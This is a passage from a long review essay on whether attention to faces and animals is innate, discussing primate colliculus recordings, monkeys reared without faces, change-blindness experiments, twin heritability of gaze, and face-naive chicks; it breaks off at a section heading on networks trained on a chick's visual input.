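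*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-controlled test with photographs. The 150 images, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and human-made objects, were matched across categories for contrast, size and spatial frequency. The 222 recorded neurons, again from two adult macaques, began to respond after about 40 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, about half responded differently to different categories, and nearly all of those responded most strongly to faces. A classifier using the activity of the whole population separated faces from other things with 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100. The face-selective areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to show a preference for faces.

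Yu and colleagues tested whether the retina's direct connection to the colliculus could explain this speed. They silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the primary visual cortex, by injecting a drug that temporarily stops neurons firing. This left the direct connection intact, so if it carried the information about faces, the preference should have survived. But the colliculus lost nearly all its visual responses, to faces and to everything else.

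*Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026) reports that silencing the LGN cut the average visual response of 115 neurons in the colliculus from 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8, a drop of 98%. The drug had not left the colliculus unable to respond to anything, because neurons there still fired normally when the monkey moved its eyes, including neurons that had just lost their visual responses. Moving, flickering and looming patterns did not produce stronger responses than still pictures, though they should suit the direct connection better. Silencing part of the primary visual cortex also reduced the responses, by 95% in a session where the picture lay wholly within the affected part of the visual field. The signals evidently travel from the retina to the LGN and then to the primary visual cortex before reaching the colliculus.

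In adult monkeys, face-preferring neurons in the colliculus now appear to depend on the cortex for practically all their visual input. This weakens an argument for Conspec, because these neurons had seemed to be the newborn's detector, still working independently of the cortex in adults. The monkeys had also been looking at faces for years, so the preference itself could be learned.

Yu and colleagues show that detecting a face would take little processing. Their model computes a weighted sum of the outputs of simple filters for edges and stripes, like those of the primary visual cortex. It separated faces from other objects about 80% of the time, which shows that early visual cortex carries enough information to detect a face quickly. But the weights came from training on labelled pictures, so the result does not settle whether evolution or experience sets them in a real brain.

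It is still unclear which visual route newborns use. The experiments silenced a mature pathway for a few hours in two monkeys aged 13 to 16 years, and a baby's brain may be wired differently. Primates do have a direct connection from retina to colliculus, and Katz and colleagues suggest that its main role may be in development, perhaps in setting up the colliculus's map of visual space. Monkeys with long-standing damage to the primary visual cortex still have visual responses in the colliculus, which suggests that other inputs can drive it in some circumstances. The newborn's cortex may also be more active than the theory assumed. Brain scans of human and macaque infants show cortical regions that respond more to faces early in infancy, according to *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, although fully selective areas develop much later.

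If crude wiring in the early visual cortex made a newborn's eyes turn to faces, the bias would still be built in, as Conspec proposes, but not where Conspec locates it. Recordings from the colliculus of newborn monkeys that had never seen a face, with and without the LGN silenced, would test both claims.

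## Monkeys reared without seeing faces

Two laboratories avoided the problem of newborns' early experience by raising monkeys from birth without letting them see a face. They drew opposite conclusions about whether the animals had an innate preference for faces.

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant macaques from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. Before seeing any real faces, the monkeys preferred human and monkey faces in photographs, and they could tell human faces apart as well as monkey faces. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards, the monkeys were good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen but had marked difficulty with faces of the other species.

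A crude built-in bias that experience then refines would produce this pattern, and many researchers interpret the result that way. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted it among the new findings that had overturned the view that face recognition develops slowly through experience. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, still cites it, along with a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without seeing faces, as evidence of an innate response to faces.

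### The monkeys with masked carers

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three rhesus macaques by hand, and everyone who cared for them wore a welder's mask. Monkeys that grow up in isolation can become depressed, which might affect where they look, so the carers played with these three several times a day and gave them toys and moving furry surrogates. A curtain hid the other monkeys, but the three could hear and smell them. All three later joined ordinary social groups. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

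The researchers scanned both groups with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Adult macaques have several face patches, which are small regions along a groove called the superior temporal sulcus that respond more to faces than to objects. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that these patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months in four normally reared infants, which were scanned repeatedly, two of them from the age of 10 days. By 200 days, the control monkeys had four or five patches in the usual places. The deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face-selective activity there or anywhere else.

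A real face region should appear in the same place in every scan, so the researchers correlated each monkey's "faces minus objects" maps across sessions. A stable preference for objects would also make these maps similar, so they repeated the correlation without the parts of the cortex that preferred objects.

| Map | Control monkeys | Deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Faces minus objects | 0.86 | 0.66 |
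| The same, without object-preferring cortex | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hands minus objects | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| The same, without object-preferring cortex | 0.26 | 0.65 |

When the researchers excluded object-preferring cortex from the calculation, the deprived monkeys' face maps had nothing in common from one scan to the next, while their hand maps were very consistent. Regions for bodies and scenes were in their normal places. The researchers also measured the map of the visual field across the cortex in two monkeys from each group. It was normal too, with a correlation of 0.82 between the group averages. Growing up without seeing faces had affected the response to faces, the one category the monkeys had never seen, without damaging the visual cortex in general.

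### What the monkeys looked at

In the gaze test, the monkeys looked freely at 266 pictures for three seconds each. Both groups tended to look at areas of high contrast, especially small dark spots and edges, and their gaze did not differ systematically on pictures without hands or faces. The researchers then focused on the 19 pictures that contained both a prominent face and prominent hands, which each monkey saw over 11 to 22 sessions. All four controls looked significantly more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked significantly more at the hands. The largest of the seven p-values was 0.00004.

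Arcaro and colleagues concluded that faces are not inherently interesting to monkeys, and that the controls had learned to look at them because doing so was rewarding. The controls' preference for faces appeared very early, months before their face patches did.

The gaze results are clear, but they don't fully support this conclusion, because the significance tests all compare faces with hands. People wearing gloves had fed these monkeys and played with them every day. A monkey with a mild innate interest in faces and a strong learned interest in hands would look more at the hands. A better test of an innate preference would compare faces with something equally conspicuous that the monkey had no reason to care about.

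The monkeys may also have learned from the masks that heads are not worth looking at, since a carer in a welder's mask has a blank panel in place of a face. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it is true, their lack of interest in faces came partly from what they learned and not only from never having seen a face.

### The dispute over Sugita's statistics

Arcaro and colleagues also argue that Sugita's experiment did not show an innate preference for faces. They say the deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in the control monkeys. They make the same point about telling faces apart, and cite page and line numbers in Sugita's paper for both claims.

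Sugita's abstract reports the preference and the ability to tell faces apart without any such qualification. Both sides agree that the average favoured faces, but they disagree about whether the difference was reliable. If Arcaro and colleagues have the statistics right, later papers that cite Sugita for an innate preference rely on a result that could be due to chance.

The criticism removes a piece of evidence for an innate preference, but it isn't evidence that the preference was absent. When one group gives a significant result and another doesn't, the second group may have been too small or too variable, so showing that the groups differ requires comparing them directly.

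The two sets of results may not conflict. Sugita compared faces with objects, and Arcaro and colleagues compared faces with hands, so the same monkey could prefer faces to objects and hands to faces. Sugita also used a different species, Japanese macaques, which according to the 2024 review respond differently from rhesus macaques to the faces of other species.

### Three animals and a late first test

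Three monkeys is a small sample, though typical for brain imaging in monkeys, and the researchers knew which animals had been deprived. But every deprived monkey differed from every control in the same direction, so more animals would probably not have changed the result. The timing of the test is a bigger problem.

To avoid exposing the deprived monkeys to faces early in life, the researchers showed them no pictures of faces until they were more than 90 days old. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* treats about 450 days of macaque development as comparable to five years of human development, a ratio of roughly four to one. At that rate, a 90-day-old macaque is comparable to a human baby of about a year. Human babies lose the newborn preference in tracking tasks in their second or third month, which would correspond to around the second to fourth week for a macaque.

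Morton and Johnson, who proposed Conspec, expected the cortex to take over control of gaze within months and direct it by what it had learned. A monkey that had never seen a face would have learned nothing about faces, so their theory predicts no preference by 90 days, which is roughly what Arcaro and colleagues found. The experiment is therefore evidence against a lasting innate preference, but not against a brief one that gets learning started.

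Arcaro and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, that looking at faces is innate but needs experience of faces to maintain it. They replied that such a predisposition would be weak and difficult to distinguish from learned behaviour. That difficulty applies to a monkey first tested at 90 days, but testing newborns could tell the two apart, because only a monkey with an innate preference should turn towards the first face-like pattern it sees.

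If an unused preference for faces disappears within 90 days, Sugita's monkeys should not have had one either, because they had gone at least six months without seeing faces. It is therefore hard to use Sugita's result as evidence for an innate preference and also attribute the later result to disuse, unless the two species differ or the preference was there all along and the hands concealed it.

### How looking could shape the cortex

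Face patches form in nearly the same places in every monkey, which is puzzling if there is no innate interest in faces. Human regions for buildings and written words also form in nearly the same places in everyone, and evolution can't have prepared a place in the brain for writing. Arcaro and colleagues propose that where people and monkeys look determines where these regions form.

Their account starts with a map that is present at birth. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the cortex, even in the high-level areas where face patches later form. Some of this cortex receives input mainly from the fovea and some mainly from the periphery. Because the fovea resolves fine detail, the map also includes biases towards certain sizes and degrees of curvature.

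Contrast and movement attract the infant's gaze, and faces have plenty of both. Faces also come with food, contact and play, and these rewards lead the infant to look at them more. Each time it looks straight at a face, the image falls on the fovea and activates the foveal part of the map. Active connections grow stronger, and cells that respond to similar things cluster together as they compete for space. After months, a region that responds most strongly to faces has formed in foveal cortex. Scenes fill the whole visual field, so scene regions form where the cortex receives input from the periphery.

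This explains much without any innate knowledge of faces, including why the deprived monkeys lost only their face patches. In the control monkeys, face patches lay mostly in foveal cortex and scene regions in peripheral cortex, and the monkeys looked at faces before the patches formed. Regions can also form for things no monkey would meet in nature. The same laboratory had earlier produced regions for symbols by training young monkeys on them. *Rapid formation of a word-selective area in macaque IT through visual experience* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reported the same for written words.

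People born with cataracts that surgeons later removed are a partial human parallel. *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex* (Rączy, Linke and colleagues, 2025) found that these people's brains were markedly less selective for faces than those of people with normal sight, while their selectivity for scenes was indistinguishable. They had missed early vision of everything, not just faces, so face regions may depend on early experience more than scene regions do.

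The deprived monkeys' hand regions are harder to explain. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* points out that these monkeys looked at hands about as much as normal monkeys look at faces. If looking were enough, the cortex that normally becomes face patches should have become hand patches. But the hand responses were strongest deeper in the sulcus, outside the most foveal strip, where control monkeys also have hand regions. The review allows that hands and faces might differ in some simple property of shape that suits them to different cortex. Arcaro and colleagues also caution that looking at hands in test pictures doesn't mean the monkeys looked at hands all day. The proposal depends on what the monkeys looked at in their cages, which the gaze test did not measure.

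Face patches in the cortex may also influence how much a monkey looks at faces. *A behavioral face preference deficit in a monkey with an incomplete face patch system* describes a female monkey that naturally lacked some of the usual face patches and had a weaker preference for faces than ten control monkeys. Data from a single adult can't show whether she looked at faces less because the patches were missing or the patches never formed because she had looked at faces less. The control infants looked at faces early, which shows that the preference can begin without mature patches, but the patches may help maintain it.

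Earlier scans of four- to six-month-old human babies had found that their future face regions responded as strongly to objects as to faces. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* used a larger sample and found a face-selective response even in the youngest babies, close to where the face region lies in adults. If human face regions form this early, visual experience has less time to shape them, although all these babies had seen faces since birth.

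*Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* also suggests a role for the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that responds to friendly, back-and-forth interaction from early infancy. Connections from this area might strengthen responses to faces in particular parts of visual cortex, in addition to any effect of reward on where babies look. Babies would then have an innate interest in social contact rather than in faces.

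### The same monkeys years later

After the deprivation ended, the three monkeys lived with others and saw faces every day. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the laboratory that raised them, reports that their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys.

Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three face-deprived monkeys two, three and five years, respectively, after they began to see faces. When shown pairs of pictures of faces, hands or objects, the two monkeys with less experience of faces still favoured hands, but the one with five years' experience no longer did. In all three, the researchers found neurons with a mixed preference for faces and hands, whereas normally reared monkeys have neurons that prefer faces alone. The researchers could identify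 the monkey in a picture, and tell whether its expression was neutral or threatening, from the activity of the control monkeys' neurons but not from that of the deprived monkeys' neurons.

Sharma and colleagues put more weight on the recovery. They conclude that the monkeys did come to look at faces and developed some neural selectivity for them, but had lasting deficits in how their neurons represented identity, expression and viewpoint.

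The slow recovery is evidence that experience can create a preference for faces in an adult monkey. It also makes a strong, permanent innate preference unlikely, because such a preference should have appeared soon after the monkeys began seeing faces. But it doesn't show what they would have looked at in their first week. Looking at faces was presumably rewarding during the years these monkeys lived with companions, yet two of the three still favoured hands, so early habits of attention evidently persist long after the circumstances that produced them have changed.

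### The comparison with a network

If reward guides where the monkeys look, their learning resembles end-to-end learning. Suppose a vision transformer had to predict, from pictures of the deprived monkeys' room, when food was about to arrive. Hands would help it predict this, so training would shift its attention to them. Training would never directly adjust its response to faces, because the pictures would contain none. If the network were then shown a face and a hand together, it would probably favour the hand, as the monkeys did.

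The likeness is limited because a single training loss adjusts all of the network, including where it attends and what it does with the information it selects. Arcaro and colleagues propose that reward changes where the monkey looks, and that a separate, activity-dependent process then changes the cortex. The cortex would develop a region for anything the monkey looked at often enough, whether or not looking at it was useful.

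Where a monkey looks also determines what it learns from. If it turns towards a hand, it gets its sharpest images of hands, so an early bias can reinforce itself by changing what the monkey sees. A standard network receives the same training pictures wherever it attends, so an early bias can only change how it processes them.

Removing faces from a network's training also had a different outcome from raising monkeys without them. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after removing every picture that contained a face. The network had no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart, and it still developed units that preferred faces, though they were less specific to faces than in a network with normal training. AlexNet has no attention component, so this result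 is about recognition rather than attention. Still, features learned from other objects can produce a preference for faces in individual units, so face-selective cells in a monkey that had never seen a face would not prove that evolution had built in a face template.

Disuse also works differently in networks. If a designer gave a network a fixed attention bonus for face-like patterns and then trained it without faces, the bonus would remain because training wouldn't change it. A bias could wear away only if it was stored in weights that the network also used for other things. A researcher can check for either kind of bias before training starts without changing the network, but a monkey has to see a face-like pattern to be tested, so the test itself gives it experience of such patterns.

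## Attention to animals in adults and the gaze of twins

Some evidence for built-in biases comes from people much older than newborns. One group of experiments tests whether adults have habits of attention that would be more useful to a prehistoric hunter than to a modern student. Another compares identical and fraternal twins to measure how much genes explain differences in where people look. Both kinds of evidence are indirect because researchers can't remove the effects of participants' past experience.

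### The animate-monitoring hypothesis

New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, proposed the animate-monitoring hypothesis, the idea that human attention includes a system that keeps checking on people and other animals, whatever the person is trying to do. For hunter-gatherers, an animal could be dangerous or a source of food, and unlike a tree, it could change direction in a fraction of a second. The main rival explanation is expertise, meaning that people learn during their lives which things are worth watching.

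Comparing attention to vehicles and animals helps separate the two explanations. People today see vehicles every day and learn from childhood that failing to notice one can be fatal, while most animals matter little to a student in California. If people learn what to attend to from experience, they should monitor vehicles at least as closely as animals.

The experiments used change blindness, people's tendency to miss even large changes in a picture when a brief interruption hides the moment of change. A photograph appeared for 250 milliseconds, then a white screen for 250 milliseconds, then the same photograph with one object missing or facing the other way, then another white screen. The cycle repeated until the participant clicked to report whether anything was changing. In a third of trials nothing changed, and false reports of a change were rare. Nobody told the participants what kind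 of object to look for, so New and colleagues treated fast and frequent detection as a sign that an object was already getting attention.

In the first two experiments, 30 and then 38 students viewed 70 scenes in which the changing object was a person, an animal, a plant, a movable object such as a stapler, or a fixed structure such as a windmill. They detected 89% of the changes to people and animals and 66% of the rest, and were one to two seconds faster to detect those to people and animals. A later experiment tested 38 students on 96 scenes, 24 from each of four categories. Another 31 people viewed the same scenes upside down.

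| Changing object | Changes detected, upright | Changes detected, upside down |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 60% |
| Animals | 89% | 65% |
| Vehicles | 63% | 47% |
| Objects that don't move by themselves | 59% | 52% |

With the scenes upright, students also noticed changes to people and animals about a second sooner than changes to vehicles. It made no difference whether the person or animal was moving or still when photographed, which counts against explaining the difference by a general sensitivity to implied motion. New and colleagues also point out that the students were no faster with people than with animals, even though people have far more practice watching other people than watching any other species.

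New and colleagues used the upside-down scenes to check whether simple visual features explained the results. Turning a picture over keeps its colours, contrasts and edges but makes the objects harder to recognise. With the first set of 70 scenes, either inverting or blurring the pictures removed the speed advantage for people and animals. With the larger set, inversion reduced the advantage but did not remove it. New and colleagues suggested that people could still recognise some of the upside-down animals. They then made the least favourable assumption, that the whole upside-down difference came from simple features, and corrected the upright scores for it. The corrected scores were still higher for animals (79%) than for vehicles (67%).

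The comparison with vehicles is weaker evidence against learning than it first appears, because the students had practised watching vehicles on real roads but were tested with photographs. They had also grown up with picture books and films in which animals are usually the focus. They could have learned to look for animals in pictures without ever needing to watch for them outdoors.

### Replacing the animals with objects

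Each scene in these experiments had its own changing object, so the animals and vehicles never appeared in the same places. Photographers tend to give an interesting subject a clear view, and anything that vanished from such a spot might be easy to notice. New and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and asked 52 other students to rate how busy and interesting each background was. The advantage for animals remained after they controlled for these ratings.

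Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, doubted that ratings could capture everything that matters about a scene, so they kept the scenes the same and swapped the objects. They first generated scenes by computer, each with about 20 animals and human-made objects on a flat green field, and matched each animal with an object of similar size, brightness, contrast and complexity. In one version, 150 people recruited online detected changes to animals faster than changes to objects (3.18 seconds versus 3.40). In the other version, each changing animal traded places with its matched object. The 127 people who saw this version detected changes to objects faster (3.07 seconds versus 3.35), so detection was still faster at the same locations.

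Hagen and Laeng had expected to find an advantage for animals and recognised that such odd scenes might have hidden one, so they obtained the 96 photographs from the 2007 experiment. The original result replicated clearly with the unaltered pictures. Participants took 2.66 seconds to detect changes to animals and 4.24 seconds for vehicles and other objects combined. Hagen and Laeng then edited the photographs to replace the animals with human-made objects, such as a pram instead of a dog in a back street. A new group detected changes to these objects in 2.72 seconds, almost as fast as the animals. To check whether the editing itself mattered, they showed a third group different animals in the same places, and this group took 2.75 seconds.

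This is strong evidence that the scenes produced most of the original effect, but it does not exclude a small effect of the animals themselves. Given how much participants varied, the difference of 0.06 seconds between animals and their replacements is compatible with a true advantage for animals of up to about 0.3 seconds, a fifth of the original gap. The inserted objects also fitted their scenes less well, scoring 3.7 out of 7 for consistency against 5.2 for the animals, and an object that looks out of place may attract attention. In the scenes where the inserted objects fitted best, people detected the animals 0.2 seconds sooner than the objects, but the difference was not significant. Hagen and Laeng replaced animals with objects but not objects with animals, because an animal would look absurd in place of a silo or a rooftop.

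Turning the 96 photographs upside down or blurring them did not remove the advantage either. People still detected changes to animals more than a second sooner in both conditions. Hagen and Laeng conclude that visual features matter more than the category of the object. The upside-down test in the 2007 supplement had already suggested this, although the 2007 paper explained the result differently.

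Other laboratories had already replicated the 2007 result, including with autistic participants and patients with amygdala damage. But as Hagen and Laeng point out, those experiments used the original photographs, in one case with a few additions. The replications show that the effect is reliable for those photographs, but any flaw in them would affect these results too.

### Later tests with other methods

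Experiments that don't use changing scenes have given mixed results. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* (2017) showed people a rapid stream of pictures. After people spot one target, they often miss a second that soon follows, an effect called the attentional blink. Participants reported animals more accurately than other things, but animals neither caused a stronger blink nor were less affected by it. This suggests that animals are easier to identify at a glance, not that they draw more attention.

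In *Chasing Animals With Split Attention* (2018), people tracked several moving pictures at once. Animals did not improve tracking and were no more distracting than human-made objects. People were somewhat better at noticing when an animal had turned to face the other way, but not when it had changed size. That pattern is odd for a system that evolved to monitor danger, since an animal that looks larger may be getting closer.

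*Animate monitoring is not uniform* (2023) reports a visual search task in which people found mammals faster than other animals, and other animals no faster than inanimate objects. Familiarity with the particular animals is an unlikely explanation, because the mammals were species that Westerners rarely meet. The paper suggests that people respond to features typical of mammals, such as fur and four limbs. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment, but if the result holds, it is wrong to describe the attentional bias as one towards anything that can move by itself. Most earlier experiments used mainly mammals, so they could not have revealed the difference.

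A modest bias towards mammals could still be innate, or people could learn it from pets, toys and pictures. The experiments with adults don't distinguish between these possibilities. The choice of photographs produced most of the large effect that had seemed too big for learning to explain.

### How alike twins look

Researchers study twins to learn why people differ. Identical twins share all the genetic variants that differ between people, while fraternal twins share half of them on average. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in where they look, and their upbringing is no more alike, genes probably explain the extra resemblance.

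Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues (2017), in *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control*, showed videos of caregivers and playing children to 41 identical and 42 fraternal pairs of twins, aged about 21 months. An eye tracker recorded the share of time each child spent looking at eyes, mouths and other things. Identical twins were very similar in how long they looked at eyes and mouths, while pairs of unrelated children were not. Identical twins also tended to begin eye movements at the same moments of a video. They resembled each other even when they had watched different videos, so the similarity was not just a shared reaction to the same images.

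Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues (2023) tested 536 five-month-old twins in *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation*. The twins came from 155 identical and 130 fraternal pairs, some with usable data from only one twin. The babies saw six displays for 20 seconds each. Every display contained a face, a scrambled version of that face, a phone, a bird and a car. The researchers recorded which picture each baby looked at first and how the baby divided its looking time among the five.

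| Measure | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers: time looking at eyes | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Toddlers: time looking at mouths | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Toddlers: time looking at objects and background | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Five-month-olds: time on the face | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Five-month-olds: first look at the face | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The resemblance extends to older children and to pictures without people. In 2017, Daniel Kennedy and colleagues tracked the eyes of 119 identical and 114 fraternal pairs, aged about 11, as they viewed 80 photographs for three seconds each. According to *Genetics governs children's gaze patterns, twin study finds* (Furfaro, 2018), the similarity between two children's maps of gaze averaged 0.60 for identical twins, 0.56 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated children, where 1 means exactly the same pattern. The differences were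 small but statistically significant, and appeared for road signs and musical instruments as well as for scenes with people.

### Estimating heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that goes with genetic differences between them. The standard twin model divides all the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to one. A is the share due to genes whose effects simply add together. C is the share due to the environment that makes twins alike, such as their parents' income. E is everything that makes twins differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins share all of A and fraternal twins share half, and both kinds share all of C, so the expected correlations are:

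identical twins: r = A + C

fraternal twins: r = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A is twice the gap between the two correlations. For the time that five-month-olds spent looking at the face:

A = 2 × (0.46 − 0.21) = 0.50

C = 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04

E = 1 − 0.46 = 0.54

A share can't be negative, but −0.04 is close enough to zero to be due to chance. Portugal and colleagues fitted the full statistical model, found no evidence for C and dropped it. The model without C gave a heritability of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.57). They estimated a heritability of 0.19 for the first look at the face.

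For toddlers' looking at eyes, the same calculation gives a heritability of 2 × (0.91 − 0.35) = 1.12, which is impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. Chance could explain this, since the confidence interval for the fraternal twins' correlation ran from 0.07 to 0.59. Another explanation could be that some genes have an effect only in combination. Identical twins share all such combinations but fraternal twins share few, so the correlation for identical twins can be more than twice that for fraternal twins. Constantino and colleagues put the heritability of looking at eyes and mouths at 0.86 to 0.90, using a broader definition that includes these combinations.

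These figures also depend on what researchers measure. *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements* (Portugal, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a heritability of only 0.19 for looking at faces in natural scenes, again at five months and with 536 twins.

### Why heritable does not mean innate

High heritability for looking at faces or eyes is not evidence of an innate bias, because heritability concerns differences between individuals. *The developing visual system* (2025), a review of vision and autism, describes the way toddlers viewed social scenes as being under "stringent genetic control", but the twin correlations don't explain why toddlers in general look at eyes.

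On average, the five-month-olds spent 44% of their looking time on the face, compared with the 20% expected if they had looked equally at all five pictures. The standard deviation between babies was 14 percentage points, and the heritability of 0.46 describes this variation. An attentional prior that all babies share would contribute to the 24-point gap between the average and chance, but comparing twins cannot show where that gap comes from.

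If every baby inherited the same pull towards faces, and babies differed only in how tired they were on the day, the pull would be completely innate but its heritability would be zero. Similarly, if a hundred neural networks had an identical fixed bonus for faces and were trained on different pictures, they might attend differently, but none of the differences would come from the bonus.

The babies' first looks come close to this case. They went to the face in 30% of trials, clearly above the 20% expected by chance, yet the heritability was low. Portugal and colleagues call this unsurprising because turning to faces helps a baby survive, and selection tends to remove genetic variation from a trait that everyone needs. However, each baby had only about six first looks, so the measure is noisy. Noise counts as part of E and lowers heritability whatever the origin of the bias, so a low figure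 isn't evidence of innateness either.

Babies may still need experience of faces, even though the twin study detected no effect of shared environment. Every baby in the sample had seen plenty of faces, and an experience that everyone has can't explain why people differ, even if the behaviour would never develop without it. The monkeys reared without faces looked at hands instead, an effect that no comparison of normally reared twins could have detected.

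A preference can also be both heritable and learned. Suppose genes make some babies smile more readily, adults respond with more face-to-face play, and the babies learn from this play that faces are worth looking at. Identical twins would both go through this and end up alike, and the result would appear as genetic in the twin model. Portugal and colleagues distinguish this route, in which the child provokes reactions from others, from one in which the child seeks out experiences. Babies can do both with their gaze long before they can crawl, because they can choose what to look at and other people can see where they are looking. Constantino and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts interactions between genes and unmeasured experience as genetic. Progress Educational Trust's *Children's visual attention is genetically controlled* reports that Charles Nelson, a neuroscientist at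 Harvard, found their results convincing but similarly warned against overemphasising the direct role of genes.

Genes might also affect gaze without directing it to any particular kind of object. *Genetic and environmental contributions to individual differences in visual attention* (Siqueiros-Sanchez, Bussu and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly 225 pairs of infant twins shifted their eyes to a new target. One highly heritable factor, probably the basic efficiency of eye movements or visual processing, explained most of the variation. A baby that moves its eyes quickly will sample a scene differently from a slow one, whatever the scene contains. Such general differences could explain some of the resemblance in how twins look at road signs.

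They probably don't explain all the results for faces. Portugal and colleagues repeated their analysis for the car, the picture that babies looked at most after the face, and found no sign of genetic effects, so the genetic influence seems to be partly specific to faces. Every display included a bird, so the car's second place is also weak evidence against an early form of animate monitoring. But the researchers did not design the displays to compare animals with vehicles, and the cars may have been more conspicuous.

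## Newly hatched chicks and networks given a newborn's visual input

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, and researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see afterwards. Researchers can therefore test them before they have seen a face, without the months of deprivation that complicate the results from monkeys. A chick's experience in a bare cage is also simple enough to simulate, so researchers can train a neural network on roughly what a chick saw, or on the activity in its retina before it hatched.

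### A chick's first sight of a face

Rosa Salva and colleagues hatched 40 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a cage lined with white paper. They covered each chick's head or eyes whenever they handled it, and kept it from seeing its reflection in its water. On the second day, they put each chick in the middle of a 45-cm runway, with a colour photograph of a human face at one end and a scrambled image with the same colours and spatial frequencies at the other.

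Over six minutes, 29 chicks approached the face first and 11 the scrambled image. Of the time they spent at either end, 71% was near the face. Because a chick could stand near a picture without attending to it, the researchers also counted the times a stationary chick turned its head to point its beak at one of the pictures. On average, 59% of these turns were towards the face, close to the 61% of looks that human newborns gave to faces in the same study.

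The scrambled image did not look like an object, so a chick that preferred any solid-looking thing would also have gone to the face. To address this, Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, used schematic patterns and found that two-day-old chicks preferred the face-like ones, whichever half of the pattern contained more features. A bias toward top-heavy patterns therefore explains less about face preference in chicks than it seems to in human newborns.

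The chicks' preference extends to other animals. In earlier experiments that Rosa Salva and colleagues review, chicks liked a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat as much as a stuffed hen, and a hen's head mounted on a box attracted them as much as the whole bird. In one experiment, the preference for a hen over a red box emerged only two to five hours after the chick had moved about, been handled or heard a hen's calls. A bias can evidently depend on experience other than seeing faces, and such a bias still counts as innate in the sense used here.

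### Recordings from chicks that had not seen faces

In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that could support this preference. They raised six chicks in cages without reflective surfaces, and everyone who fed or handled the birds wore a black mask. The chicks first learned to watch a screen showing an empty head shape, because a feeder sometimes opened and gave them mealworms. Between the 8th and 12th days after hatching, the chicks saw the head shape with dots inside it for half a second at a time. The researchers recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium (NCL), a high-level area of the bird brain that combines information from several senses and has a role in attention and decisions.

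The face-like pattern had two dots above one. The comparison patterns were the same three dots upside down, three dots in a line, both eyes alone, each eye alone and the beak alone. A neuron counted as selective for a pattern if its response to that pattern differed from its responses to each of the others for at least a tenth of a second. By this standard, 43 neurons (8%) were selective for the face. Shuffling the trials gave a chance level of about 20 neurons.

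Another 39 neurons were selective for the beak, and 33 each for the upside-down and linear patterns, which was only just above chance. So the NCL does not contain many more neurons tuned to a face than to other arrangements of dots, and nearly half of the 43 face-selective neurons could be false positives. Their weaker responses to the upside-down and linear patterns are also expected, because that was the criterion for including them.

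Other results suggest that the tuning to faces is real. A classifier using all the recorded neurons picked out the upright face from 11 patterns 24% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. When Kobylkov and colleagues left out the face-selective neurons, the classifier could not tell upright from upside-down faces. They also tested lopsided faces, with the eyes shifted to one side, which they had not used to select the neurons. A classifier trained to separate faces from non-faces labelled these as faces about a quarter of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary non-faces. If the neurons had passed the selection test only by luck, the classifier should have labelled lopsided faces as faces no more often than it did the other non-faces.

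The recordings bear on the dispute about monkeys reared without faces. Arcaro and colleagues had proposed that face regions develop from an inborn map of the visual field that favours certain sizes and curves. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that an upright and an upside-down face have the same spatial frequencies, so sensitivity to such simple features can't explain why an animal responds to one more than the other. They also suggest that months without faces could have damaged the monkeys' cortical development, whereas the chicks went without faces for little more than a week.

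This is good evidence that a brain can be tuned to the arrangement of a face without having seen one. But the NCL has no exact counterpart in primates and is probably not where a chick first detects a face. About a third of the face-selective neurons began their longest selective response after the pattern had disappeared. The NCL receives much of its visual input along a pathway that starts in the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, and Kobylkov and colleagues say that only recordings from such areas in inexperienced animals could show whether detection happens there. They also did not test whether the neurons' activity predicts where a chick looks, so any link between these neurons and the preference is still an inference.

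### Networks raised in a chick's chamber

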